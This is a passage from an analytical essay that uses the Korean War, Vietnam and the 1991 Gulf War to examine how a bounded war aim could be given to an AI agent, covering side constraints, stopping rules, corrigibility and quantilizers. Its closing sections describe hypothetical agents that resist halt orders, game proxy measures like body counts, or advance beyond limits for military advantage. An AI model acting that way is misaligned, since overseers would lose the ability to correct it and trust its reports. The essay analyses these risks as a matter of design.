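Even within these limits, American bombers destroyed much of North Korea's cities without nuclear weapons. The limits could also change or be violated without leading to a general war. The United States bombed the Yalu power plants in June 1952, and some American pilots chased enemy jets into Manchuria against orders.

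Enemies can keep limits of this kind because each can see what the other is holding back. Thomas Rijntalder, in Military Strategy Magazine, quotes the strategist Lawrence Freedman's remark that "it takes two to keep a war limited". Chinese commanders knew that an air attack on Pusan could bring American bombers to Manchuria, and the Americans knew that bombing Manchuria could put Pusan and the bases in Japan at risk. Concealment also helped, because Soviet leaders could deny that their pilots were fighting, and American officials avoided telling a public that might have demanded retaliation.

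### Political control and the dispute over means

The Eisenhower administration wanted to avoid another Korea. Its policy, which critics called massive retaliation, relied on the threat of nuclear attack to deter even local aggression. Civilian strategists including William Kaufmann, Robert Osgood and Henry Kissinger attacked it. Two of their objections, as Warrington summarizes them, were that an enemy would not believe the United States would start a nuclear war over a small provocation, and that a government that thought only of total victory would have no way to pursue a lesser one.

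Osgood and Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wanted political leaders to control every important aspect of a war. Echevarria (2021) explains in *Bernard Brodie, Robert Osgood, and Limited War* that both expected armed conflict to escalate almost automatically to the greatest possible violence. Traditional military principles told a commander to concentrate his forces, take the offensive and seek a decisive battle. Brodie thought that following these principles could be suicidal against an enemy able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and that force could therefore be useful only if it served limited aims. Osgood wanted leaders to restrain both the aggressive instincts of the military and the passions of the public. He wrote that "the decisive limitation upon war is the limitation of the objectives of war".

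Korea only partly supports the argument that civilian control keeps a war limited. MacArthur pressed for more than the government eventually wanted, but Truman, Acheson and Marshall also approved the advance into North Korea. In 1951 the Joint Chiefs helped keep the war limited. Civilian control could limit the war's aims only while civilian leaders wanted them limited. Vietnam later raised further doubts about limited-war theory.

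Kaufmann and Kissinger disagreed about whether to use nuclear weapons in a limited war. In *Military Policy and National Security* (1956), Kaufmann favored strong conventional forces that could wear an enemy down until it preferred to settle. He wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of such a war because their use would make it much harder to contain. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), Kissinger argued that the United States could fight a limited nuclear war. Small, mobile units would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and the two governments would understand in advance which targets and weapon sizes were off limits.

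The evidence mostly favored Kaufmann. In a 1955 NATO exercise, umpires calculated that more than 300 simulated nuclear strikes would have killed about 1.7 million Germans. Most Germans would not have considered such a war limited. Rijntalder notes that most American war games on limited nuclear war between the 1960s and the 1980s ended in total nuclear war. By 1961 Kissinger himself had come to favor relying more on conventional forces.

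### Schelling and conspicuous lines

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies might settle on limits without negotiating them, mainly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He began with situations in which people want to coordinate but cannot talk. For example, he asked people to choose heads or tails, knowing that they would win only if a partner made the same choice. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. When he asked others where and when they would meet a stranger in New York with no prior arrangement, a majority chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People picked the answer they thought the other person would expect them to pick.

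Schelling argued that enemies in a limited war have a similar problem, although their interests also conflict. Both may prefer some limit to none, but each would like the limit that favors it. If they cannot discuss it, they need a line that both can recognize and that neither can easily move by a small amount. Rivers, coastlines and national borders meet this requirement, as does a complete ban on a weapon. "No gas" is clearer than a rule that permits gas only in defense or only against soldiers, because the two sides could argue about every exception. If one side breaks a simple rule, both know it, and neither can tell where the other will stop next.

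The same reasoning explains why not using nuclear weapons at all mattered more than limiting their size. A small nuclear weapon might do less damage than a heavy conventional raid, but using it would cross a line that everyone recognized, and no equally obvious line separates one nuclear weapon from ten. This reasoning does not settle whether fear of nuclear war makes such limits last.

In Korea, the Yalu largely worked as Schelling's theory would predict. It was a river as well as a border, and American ground forces never crossed it. The ban on non-Korean troops near the frontier was a much less obvious line, set by American orders, that MacArthur could redraw. But the 38th parallel, the most famous line in the war, stopped neither side. North Korean, UN and Chinese forces crossed it in turn. The armistice line eventually followed the battlefront, although the communist negotiators had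 first proposed the parallel. A conspicuous line therefore gives enemies a place to stop only if both would rather stop than try for more, and after Inchon the Americans believed they could gain more.

### Success and the loss of a limit

Success can lead even careful leaders to adopt larger aims. Inchon made the destruction of the North Korean army more likely and apparently easier, so a planner weighing benefits against risks had grounds to recommend going further. But the victory was little evidence of what China would do. An AI agent with excellent information about the battlefield and poor information about Beijing could make the same mistake. Written conditions might not prevent it, since MacArthur had such conditions in 1950, and both he and Washington interpreted or changed them in favor of continuing. Someone other than the successful commander or agent needs to decide whether the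 conditions for a larger aim still hold.

An action that gains ground can also destroy a limit that both sides relied on. As American troops approached the Yalu, they removed the buffer between themselves and Chinese forces. An agent that measured success by territory taken and enemy units destroyed would have counted most of October 1950 as a triumph. That measure would have missed the loss of the buffer, because the buffer's value depended on what Chinese leaders expected and feared.

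On November 5, 1950, MacArthur ordered an air attack on the Yalu bridges to slow the flow of Chinese troops. The next day his headquarters told the Army staff about it as a routine matter. His air commander, General George Stratemeyer, thought the order deserved more attention and sent a separate message to the Air Force in Washington. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Lovett saw that bombs might fall on Chinese territory. Acheson telephoned Truman, who postponed the raid until MacArthur could justify it. After MacArthur protested, Truman allowed him to bomb the Korean ends of the bridges. An AI agent in Stratemeyer's place would have had to recognize that a militarily useful order might break a limit meant to keep the war from spreading to China, and report it before the bombers left.

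## Vietnam and the trouble with limits and measures

American officials went into Vietnam with a theory of limited war, which Truman's government had lacked in Korea. The Geneva agreements of 1954 had divided Vietnam between a communist North, governed from Hanoi, and a South that the United States supported. By 1964 the South was losing to the National Liberation Front (NLF), an insurgent movement that Hanoi backed and Americans called the Viet Cong. President Lyndon Johnson wanted an independent, stable and noncommunist South Vietnam, but he also wanted to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war. His government tried to do both by slowly increasing the pressure on the North. Because the South had no front line, it judged progress there largely by counting enemy dead.

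### Gradual escalation as a procedure

In November 1964 a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, set out three courses of action, which Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, reconstructs from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's own history of the war. Option A was more aid, with air strikes on the North whenever the enemy attacked Americans. Option B, the "full squeeze", was heavy and systematic bombing, with no negotiations until the United States had what it wanted. Option C was the "progressive squeeze and talk". Rosen finds that Johnson's conduct of the war most closely resembled Option C, which works as a procedure:

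1. Apply a measured amount of force.
2. Signal that more will follow, and that it will stop if the enemy negotiates.
3. Wait for the enemy to yield.
4. If he does not, increase the force and repeat.

The procedure seemed to leave officials in control. John McNaughton, the Pentagon official who drafted the options, wrote that the United States could choose at any time "to escalate or not". Johnson later said that if China threatened to retaliate, he would have plenty of time to ease off.

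The procedure would work only if the enemy cared more about what the next round threatened than about what the Americans wanted him to give up. It also has no step for an enemy who understands the signal and still refuses. An AI agent that followed it would keep raising the pressure until it reached a ceiling or somebody stopped it.

Officials had been warned about this. In May 1964, intelligence analysts judged that the bombing under discussion would not seriously reduce the communists' ability to fight, though it might have some effect on Hanoi's will. A review committee under General Victor Krulak thought the North's leaders would respond only to damage "of great magnitude". Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, complained that his colleagues were thinking too much about damage and not enough about "the signal we wish to send". Bundy himself predicted that Option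 C would drag on and anger both those who wanted a quick result and those who wanted no war.

### Rolling Thunder

Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against the North, began on March 2, 1965. According to Parks (1982), 104 American and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a supply depot and a minor naval base. There were no more attacks that week. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history, describes a single day of bombing in the second week, then more targets on more days in the third, as the bombing moved gradually toward Hanoi.

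Air Force leaders had wanted sixteen to twenty-eight days of concentrated attacks on transport, electric power and industry. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against this because they could not predict how China and the Soviet Union would react. Rusk had worked on Asian policy in the State Department during the Korean War and had seen the results of misjudging China.

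Johnson chose the targets at Tuesday lunches with Rusk, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. They approved targets for one or two weeks at a time, and no military officer regularly attended until October 1967. Hanoi stayed off limits until the summer of 1966. After that, commanders needed Johnson's personal approval to bomb within thirty miles of the center of Hanoi, ten miles of the center of the port of Haiphong, or thirty miles of the Chinese border. He also halted the campaign completely eight times, once for Buddha's birthday. The lunch group did not publish its decisions, so commanders received conflicting guidance. Pilots could attack a moving convoy but not a bridge with no traffic on it, and nobody gave them a precise definition of a moving target.

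Officials soon stopped believing that the bombing worked as a signal. By early April, after only six missions, McGeorge Bundy was urging Johnson to rely on ground troops. From July, political leaders mainly wanted the bombing to restrict supplies to enemy forces in the South.

Hanoi adapted between rounds of bombing. According to *Rolling Thunder*, a short US Navy history (Cox, 2018), the early attacks hardened Hanoi's resolve and spurred it to build one of the world's most sophisticated air-defense networks. By August 1967 the North had about 200 missile sites, 7,000 anti-aircraft guns and 80 fighters. China and the Soviet Union sent so much aid that North Vietnam's national product rose every year of the campaign.

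Cox gives totals of about 306,000 attack sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft, and 864,000 tons of bombs and missiles. The yearly figures in *The War in Numbers* (2024), another chapter of the same history, add up to only about 643,000 tons for 1965 through 1968, perhaps partly because they omit some types of aircraft. The bombing destroyed 65% of the North's oil storage capacity and 59% of its power plants, and it killed an estimated 52,000 civilians. The Americans lost 921 aircraft, and Hanoi kept supporting the war.

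Even Johnson's best-known restriction did not reduce the bombing. On March 31, 1968, he announced that he was substantially reducing hostilities and confined the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam, but he did not limit how much aircraft could drop there. In April the tonnage dropped on the North almost doubled, from 10,698 to 19,705.

### Why the signal failed

Johnson was signaling to several governments at once, and he needed them to draw different conclusions. McNaughton thought it important that China and the Soviet Union understand that the United States did not mean to destroy North Vietnam. But Hanoi could draw the same conclusion, and a government that expects to survive has less reason to give in. The restrictions that made a wider war less likely therefore also weakened the threat against Hanoi.

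In *Everything You Think You Know About Limited War is Wrong*, Stoker (2016) points out that the United States had a limited aim, while North Vietnam had the unlimited aim of eliminating the South Vietnamese state. The bombing threatened an economy with one steel mill, one cement factory and fewer than ten power plants. Hanoi's leaders could accept those losses if they expected to unify the country. They also expected to outlast the Americans. Warrington describes their strategy as attrition, meant to exploit a stronger opponent's fatigue until that opponent no longer considered the war worth fighting.

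Many airmen blame the restrictions instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* argues that gradual escalation deprived the strikes of their impact and gave the North time to recover. The foreword to *Gradual failure* (Van Staaveren, 2002), the Air Force's official history, says the service had never operated with "so many restraints and to so little effect". The growth of Hanoi's air defenses supports this view.

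Supply figures suggest that unrestricted bombing of North Vietnam would not have cut off the communist forces in the South. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* reports that enemy battalions there fought on average one day in thirty. The communist forces in the South needed only about 34 tons of supplies a day from outside it. North Vietnam was importing about 5,700 tons a day and had the capacity to import 17,200. In February 1967, Defense Department analysts estimated that unrestricted bombing and mining of the harbors would reduce that capacity to 7,200 tons, still more than the North was importing.

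Supporters of heavier bombing often cite Linebacker II, the eleven-day campaign that President Richard Nixon ordered in December 1972, after which Hanoi signed a peace agreement. By then the communists were fighting a more conventional war that needed far more supplies. Nixon also had more modest aims than Johnson. He would accept the return of American prisoners, an American withdrawal, and a South Vietnam that stayed noncommunist for a decent interval.

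### Counting the dead

In the South, General William Westmoreland, the American commander from 1964 to 1968, relied on attrition. If the communists lost soldiers faster than they could replace them, they might eventually give up. According to the magazine Guernica, the body count was supposed to show whether this "crossover point" was near.

To estimate the enemy's total losses, American headquarters in Saigon started with the number of enemy dead that troops counted after a fight. For every 100 dead, it added 28 to allow for wounded soldiers who would die later or never fight again. By 1967 it was adding 35.

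Headquarters pressed units for high body counts, and a low count could hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Some officers counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers, and others made up the figures. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam, recalled telling superiors that he did not know the body count. They told him to make one up, so he would say 250. Young combat officers quoted in *Vietnam War body count controversy* described quotas and orders to recount until they had enough.

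In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 64% replied. Jones, of the US Army War College, reports that 61% of them called body counts "often inflated" and 55% thought the ratio of enemy to friendly dead was a misleading guide to progress. One general told Kinnard that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their commands, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. The generals had a motive to blame the system after a failed war, but admissions like Schwarzkopf's are harder to dismiss because they reflect badly on the speaker. Not every commander sought high body counts. General Frederick Weyand told an interviewer that he neither knew nor much cared what his division's count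 was, HistoryNet reports.

A measure can also distort behavior even when no one lies. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to find the NLF. An AI agent given a similar number as its objective could do the same while reporting every search accurately.

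In the air war, the Navy and the Air Force competed to fly the most sorties after Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who directed the bombing, divided North Vietnam into zones in April 1966. Some commanders raised their totals by sending out aircraft with partial bomb loads, which exposed more pilots to enemy fire for the same weight of bombs. One Navy pilot said he had attacked a heavily defended bridge with no bombs, only his 20-millimeter cannon.

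The total for enemy losses may still have been roughly right, because uncounted deaths may have balanced the invented ones. *The War in Numbers* argues that most deaths among communist soldiers happened where nobody could count them, under artillery fire, in bombed jungle or from disease. The American claim of 851,000 communist soldiers killed from 1965 to 1972 does not clearly conflict with the Vietnamese government's later estimate of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing in the whole war.

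But even with an accurate count, Westmoreland could not have known when the enemy would stop. According to American figures that Rosen cites, the communists lost 291,000 soldiers in 1968, a year of very heavy fighting, and replaced them with 298,000. They could usually avoid large American units, so they had considerable control over their losses.

The crossover point also depended on the enemy's strength, and headquarters distorted that figure too. In 1967 its published total was 297,000, while analysts were finding evidence for well over 400,000. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked an increase. In October headquarters stopped counting the NLF's part-time militias and political workers, and the total fell to 235,852. It estimated that 55,744 North Vietnamese regular troops were in the South at the end of January 1968, and later revised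 the figure to 93,501. By then the communists had launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, and the low estimates had probably helped them achieve surprise.

### Rival explanations

Rosen blames much of the failure on limited-war theory, arguing that Osgood and Schelling treated war as bargaining and left out the problem of how to fight it. In 1961 and 1962 American officials had discussed patrols and village security in some detail, but as the risks grew, they turned to sending signals. In March 1965 McNaughton tried to replace the first Marines bound for Vietnam with a lighter airborne brigade, apparently because heavy units would look as if they had come to stay. That month Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, asked what strategy the troops were to follow and proposed a sixty-day trial before more arrived. He got no answer, and within a month Washington had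 authorized 82,000 troops. When Clark Clifford became defense secretary in 1968, he "couldn't get hold of a plan to win the war".

Rosen gives strong evidence that officials neglected strategy, but weaker evidence that limited war theory caused the neglect. He also blames inexperience, distrust between civilians and generals, and Johnson's reluctance to set priorities. Some of the worst military choices had military causes. In 1964 Westmoreland had urged the South Vietnamese to spread out in small units, and the NLF destroyed many of them. After that he preferred large operations, which the enemy could see coming. Rosen thinks small patrols with rapid reinforcement would have worked better, citing their success in the Mekong Delta in 1969.

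He is probably too optimistic about what such tactics could achieve. He says more than 90% of South Vietnam's hamlets were at least relatively secure by 1970, but *The War in Numbers* puts the share under reasonable government control at about four-fifths. It reports that less than 4% were in the best category, because officials had chosen to spread control thinly over as many hamlets as possible.

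Colonel Harry Summers, a veteran of Korea and Vietnam, argued in *On Strategy* (1982) that the United States lost sight of its objective. In his view, it stayed on the strategic defensive and concentrated on nation-building in the South, when the real enemy was North Vietnam. He criticized Johnson for not mobilizing the country and the Joint Chiefs for not insisting that he do so. His argument has some support. In Kinnard's survey, 68% of the generals said the war's objectives were less clear than they might have been or needed rethinking, and it was North Vietnam's regular army that completed the conquest of the South in 1975.

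*The Air Wars in Vietnam* disagrees with Summers, arguing that the main enemy in Johnson's time was the NLF, whose members often fought because the Saigon government was corrupt and mistreated them. In August 1967, by one American count, 245,000 of the 300,000 communist soldiers in the South belonged to the NLF. The chapter probably underrates Hanoi, which sent large numbers of regular troops south before Tet. Even so, a campaign against the North would have left much of the war in the South unresolved.

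Stoker, who also wrote *Are We at War?*, blames limited-war thinking for teaching American leaders not to seek victory, by which he means achieving the war's political purpose. This criticism fits much of Johnson's conduct, but Johnson did have a political purpose. He lacked a military objective that would produce a stable South Vietnam, and a firmer commitment to victory would not have given him one.

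The reply to all three critics is that a wider war was dangerous and could not have produced the state Johnson wanted. China's intervention in Korea had shown the danger, and China did send air-defense and engineering troops to North Vietnam, although they stayed out of the ground fighting in the South. No one can know whether an American invasion of the North would have brought in a Chinese army, but Johnson had good reason not to take the risk.

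South Vietnam's political weakness was even harder to overcome. Its government changed seven times in 1964, five times by coup, and none of the new governments had popular support. Heavy firepower in the countryside often made the problem worse. American forces declared some areas "free fire zones" after removing the inhabitants, assuming that anyone still there was an enemy. Villagers who returned to their homes and family graves sometimes died in attacks on these zones, and survivors had reason to join the NLF.

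All three critics identify real mistakes, but none shows how more force would have created a government that the South Vietnamese would support. By Clausewitz's rule, Johnson should have reduced his aim or made peace once the sacrifices exceeded the value of the political goal. Gradual escalation made this harder, because each increase was small and there was always another one to try.

### Limited aims and overwhelming force

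Many American officers came out of Vietnam distrusting the very phrase "limited war". In November 1984, a year after a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger proposed six tests for sending troops into combat:

- The United States or its allies have a vital interest at stake.
- The government commits enough force and clearly intends to win.
- It has clearly defined political and military objectives.
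- It keeps reassessing whether the forces still fit the objectives.
- It has a reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress.
- It uses force only as a last resort.

The tests would almost certainly have ruled out Rolling Thunder as Johnson ran it. Secretary of State George Shultz thought they were so demanding that they would weaken diplomacy, which sometimes needs a credible threat of force.

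General Colin Powell, who had been Weinberger's military assistant, became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1989. What became known as the Powell doctrine also called for a clear political objective and stressed decisive force over gradual pressure. Stoker quotes Powell as saying, "As soon as they tell me 'surgical,' I head for the bunker." He objected to governments that use a little force to see what happens, but his doctrine left room for a limited political aim.

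The Gulf War of 1991 combined such an aim with overwhelming force. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council authorized member states to use force to make it leave and to restore peace in the area. President George H. W. Bush sent more than 500,000 American troops. After more than five weeks of bombing, a ground offensive drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours. Political leaders still restricted how the war was fought. After American bombs killed hundreds of civilians in a Baghdad shelter, Washington tightened control over targets in the city.

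Conditions in the 1991 Gulf War were much better than in Vietnam. Anyone could see whether the Iraqi army had left Kuwait, and Kuwait had a government ready to return. Iraq's rulers could withdraw their army and stay in power, and the Soviet Union did not help them. The American aim still wavered, as Stoker notes. Two weeks before the ceasefire, Bush publicly urged Iraqis to force their president, Saddam Hussein, to step aside. When many of them rebelled in March, Saddam's forces crushed them, and American aircraft patrolled parts of Iraq for the next twelve years.

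Bush stopped the offensive while it was still succeeding. Part of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, escaped with many of its tanks. An agent seeking maximal military advantage would have continued the offensive to destroy those tanks, but the coalition had already freed Kuwait.

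## How a bounded war aim could be given to an AI agent

An AI agent directing an offensive like the one that freed Kuwait in 1991 would have to be designed to stop once its government had what it wanted. Each of the main limits on war has an imperfect counterpart among the properties that AI researchers try to build into agents. A limited aim corresponds to a goal that an agent can complete, and restricted means correspond to side constraints, or rules that exclude certain actions. Ending a war corresponds to a stopping rule, and political control corresponds to corrigibility.

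### Four limits on war and four properties of an agent

An agent can complete a goal such as driving the enemy back across the border, but if it maximizes its chance of success, it may always find more to do. Suppose it is 97% sure that the enemy has crossed the border and cannot return. Destroying the enemy's supply depots might raise that to 98%, and occupying the enemy's capital to 99%. The Joint Chiefs reasoned somewhat like this about the 38th parallel in July 1950. To keep an agent from continuing in this way, officials would have to set a level of certainty at which it should stop, and so accept some chance of having to fight again.

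A side constraint rules out an action no matter how useful it is. A penalty is weaker. If officials subtract 50 points for crossing a river, the agent will still cross whenever reaching the far bank is worth more than 50 points. Constraints on places and weapons are fairly easy to check, but in Korea Truman's government most wanted to avoid a wider war, which many different actions could have caused. Officials can't forbid everything that might bring in a third power, because almost any military action might. They would have to set a maximum acceptable chance of that happening, and the constraint's reliability would depend on how accurately the agent estimated that chance.

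Limits in war are also reciprocal, as they were over Manchuria and Pusan, but a fixed constraint holds whatever the enemy does. An enemy who learned that an agent would never strike his airfields could use them freely. If officials add an exception for enemy violations, the agent has to decide whether a violation has occurred, perhaps within minutes and from poor data.

A stopping rule sets the point at which the agent ends its operations, such as a date, a number of casualties or a line on the map. Clausewitz's advice to make peace once the effort exceeds the value of the political object would be a stopping rule if anyone could measure both on the same scale. Even then, the rule could only stop the agent's own operations, and ending a war takes both sides. Fighting in Korea continued for two years after the armistice talks opened. An enemy who discovers the date or casualty limit also has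 a reason to hold out until it is reached. An agent that stopped during a withdrawal could strand the troops it was directing, so planners would need to prepare a safe position for it to stop in.

The agent's incentives make corrigibility difficult to build. An agent that has an advantage of 65 and expects to reach 100 loses 35 points if it accepts a halt. If its designers awarded it 35 points for being halted, it would have no reason to resist the order, but also no reason to protect the radio link that carries it. If they awarded more, it would gain by provoking a halt.

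Political control would also require a ranking of authorities that the agent can verify and that a theater commander can't rewrite. An agent that readily accepted correction from MacArthur's headquarters would have dropped the restriction on non-Korean troops near the Chinese frontier when MacArthur did.

### Three courses of action

A small example with invented numbers shows how these designs behave. An army has pushed an invader back to the old border. It can hold the border, take a buffer zone on the other side, or advance to the enemy's far frontier, where a third power may enter the war. If that happens, the government loses 300 points of political value.

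| Course | Military advantage | Political value before the risk of a wider war | Chance that the third power enters | Expected cost of a wider war | Expected political value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the old border | 40 | 100 | 0.05 | 15 | 85 |
| Take a buffer zone | 65 | 105 | 0.15 | 45 | 60 |
| Advance to the far frontier | 100 | 130 | 0.50 | 150 | −20 |

The expected loss is the chance of a wider war multiplied by 300, and the last column is the political value minus that loss. The buffer zone adds a good deal of military advantage but very little political value, because the government mainly wanted its border back.

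An agent that maximizes military advantage advances to the far frontier, the worst of the three courses. It could judge the enemy and the third power correctly, forecast the chance of a wider war perfectly, and still advance, because that chance has no effect on its score.

If officials told the agent to maximize expected political value instead, it would hold the border. That would be a large improvement, but the agent's choice would still depend on its forecast of intervention. At a 0.15 chance of intervention, the expected loss of 45 reduces the value of advancing from 130 to 85, the same as holding the border. Below that chance, the agent would prefer to advance. An agent that shared MacArthur's confidence that China would not intervene would therefore have advanced even with the right objective.

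Side constraints also work fairly well here. If officials forbid any move beyond the buffer zone, an agent that maximizes advantage takes the buffer zone, which has an expected political value of 60. If they forbid any course with more than a 0.10 chance of a wider war, the agent holds the border. Both rules require officials to know beforehand which courses are dangerous.

### Why a satisficer may still choose the worst course

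A satisficer that needs a military advantage of 40 may pick any of the three courses, because all three provide at least that much. Its choice depends on details unrelated to the war, such as the order in which it considers the courses. Raising the requirement to 65 makes matters worse, because it rules out the best course, holding the border, and keeps the other two.

Officials could also set an upper limit. An agent told to gain at least 40 points of advantage and no more than 50 would have to hold the border. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) concerns agents that aim for set levels of several quantities on average. Aiming for an average can be risky in war. An agent told to reach an average advantage of 70 could toss a coin between holding the border, which scores 40, and advancing to the far frontier, which scores 100. It would then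 choose the worst course half the time. A second target, for the chance of a wider war, could rule out the coin toss.

A satisficer might also hand its work to a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. An agent responsible for a sector of the front could pass the planning to software that seeks every possible advantage, and the plan would easily meet the agent's requirement.

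### How a quantilizer limits the damage

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximizing agent. A quantilizer picks at random from the best of the actions that a trusted actor might take. It works in four steps:

1. The designers supply a base distribution, which lists the actions a trusted actor might take and the probability of each.
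2. The agent ranks these actions by its objective.
3. It works down the ranking until it has collected a chosen fraction of the total probability, called q.
4. It picks an action at random from that fraction, in proportion to the probabilities collected.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the trusted actor. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer, but it never does anything the trusted actor would never do.

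Suppose the trusted actors in the example are experienced staff officers who would hold the border with probability 0.6, take the buffer zone with probability 0.3 and advance to the far frontier with probability 0.1. The agent ranks these courses by military advantage and keeps the top half of the total probability, so q is 0.5. That half consists of the 0.1 for the advance, the 0.3 for the buffer zone and 0.1 of the 0.6 for holding the border. Dividing each by 0.5 gives the agent's probabilities, which are 0.2 for the advance, 0.6 for the buffer zone and 0.2 for the border.

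The agent's expected cost of a wider war is 60, compared with 37.5 for the staff officers. Taylor proved that such an increase has a ceiling. A quantilizer can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted actor does. If D(a) is the probability that the trusted actor takes action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up over all the actions gives the general bound. For any cost that is never negative,

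expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the trusted actor / q.

Here the guaranteed ceiling is 37.5 divided by 0.5, or 75. An agent that uses the top tenth of the distribution can do at most ten times as much harm as the trusted actor, and one that uses the top hundredth can do at most a hundred times as much.

The bound covers costs that nobody included in the objective. It still applies in the example, where the agent ranks courses only by military advantage and has no information about the third power. Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind, since the hidden cost could fall on exactly the action that an agent favors more strongly than 1/q allows.

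Even with a guaranteed limit on harm, the quantilizer is not a good choice here. Its expected political value is 49, compared with 67 for the staff officers on their own and 85 for always holding the border. It does worse than the officers because military advantage ranks the three courses in the reverse order of their political value, so the further the agent moves from imitating the officers, the worse the result. With q at 0.1, it would always advance to the far frontier.

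### What tests and theory add

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey, an Oxford researcher, tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. A car was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but its score depended on how far to the right it was. A hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The agents that maximized the score exploited these flaws in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than they did each time.

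A quantilizer that used the top hundredth of the demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Carey's abstract is more favorable to quantilizers than these results are. The results suggest that a quantilizer is a good replacement for a maximizer with a flawed objective, but not necessarily for competent people.

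Carey also worked out when the theoretical guarantee helps. If effects left out of the objective can be disastrous but only modestly good, a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result. If they can be very good but only modestly bad, either imitation or maximizing gives a better guarantee. If they can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because large gains may offset large losses in the trusted actor's average. War looks most like the last case. An advance may draw a nuclear power into the war, or it may cause an enemy government to collapse and save years of fighting. Taylor's limit on harm would still hold, but a government that cares about the net result could not rely on it.

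War also involves many decisions against an opponent who adapts. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes ten separate choices and uses the top half of the distribution each time. It could follow a particular sequence of ten actions up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often as the staff officers would. If the third power would enter only after ten provocations in a row, the limit on the expected harm from its entry would rise from 2 to 1,024 times the officers' figure. Designers could avoid this by having the agent choose a whole campaign plan at once, but they would then need a trustworthy distribution of whole campaigns.

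It is hard to say where a trustworthy distribution would come from, a question *Embedded Agency* (2019) also raises. The bound is relative to the trusted actor, so a quantilizer based on the likely decisions of Truman and his advisers in October 1950 would have advanced into North Korea as they did. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that if designers instead used a language model to generate the likely actions, they would lose the formal guarantee relative to human behavior. The model might also produce actions that a very capable or deceptive agent would take but no staff officer would consider.

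Armed forces may dislike limited optimization simply because it could make an agent perform worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the reduction to be significant, because limited optimization restricts good plans as well as bad ones, and does not consider the added safety worth the loss. A general whose rival fields a maximizing agent would probably find that argument persuasive. In the example, though, most of the performance lost is military advantage that the government did not need.

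### Whether officials can specify what they want

In a real war, somebody has to produce the column of political values that the example supplies. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a third power will enter the war. Judgment means deciding what the possible results are worth. They say the most important act of judgment is defining the "utility function", which in war consists of objectives and limits such as rules of engagement. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and they argue that this makes human judgment more valuable, much as cheap bread increases the demand for butter.

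Officials can sometimes make a judgment once and let a machine apply it to many cases, provided they can define precisely the conditions for each action. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to happen mostly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are usually sparse and judgments difficult. Combining a clear goal with sparse data is especially risky, because the machine may pursue the goal very efficiently based on a bad prediction. One example is an order to advance while the chance of intervention is below 0.10. The threshold is exact, but great powers have intervened in too few comparable wars for anyone to estimate the chance well.

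Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, write that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war. The enemy also has reason to make both worse. If an agent becomes good at solving one problem, the enemy will try to present it with a different one or feed it false data. Communist units in Vietnam did much the same to human forces by avoiding large battles.

The military ethicist Neil Renic doubts that success in war can have a general measure. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026), he points out that success for Ukraine could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The threshold may change during the war, so patterns from other wars may be irrelevant. He thinks an AI system would have correctly predicted NATO's quick military victory in Libya in 2011,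 but would have given little insight into the country's political disintegration afterward unless somebody had counted that as part of the result.

Renic writes mainly about the initial decision to use force, including limited strikes that may escalate into open war, but his argument applies just as well to decisions during a war. He shows that choosing among the three meanings of success in Ukraine is a political decision, and that an objective written one month may be wrong by the next. His argument doesn't rule out specifying an aim, because a government needs a measure only for the war it is fighting, and each of the three meanings is definite enough to guide a plan.

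Some objects are also much easier to specify than others. An agent could have used sensors to check whether the Iraqi army had left Kuwait. It would have had no comparable way to check whether South Vietnam had become stable and independent, so officials would have had to use a proxy, a countable quantity that stood in for what they wanted. An agent would then have pursued the proxy much more thoroughly than the officers who competed over body counts did.

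### Whether a machine could make the judgment itself

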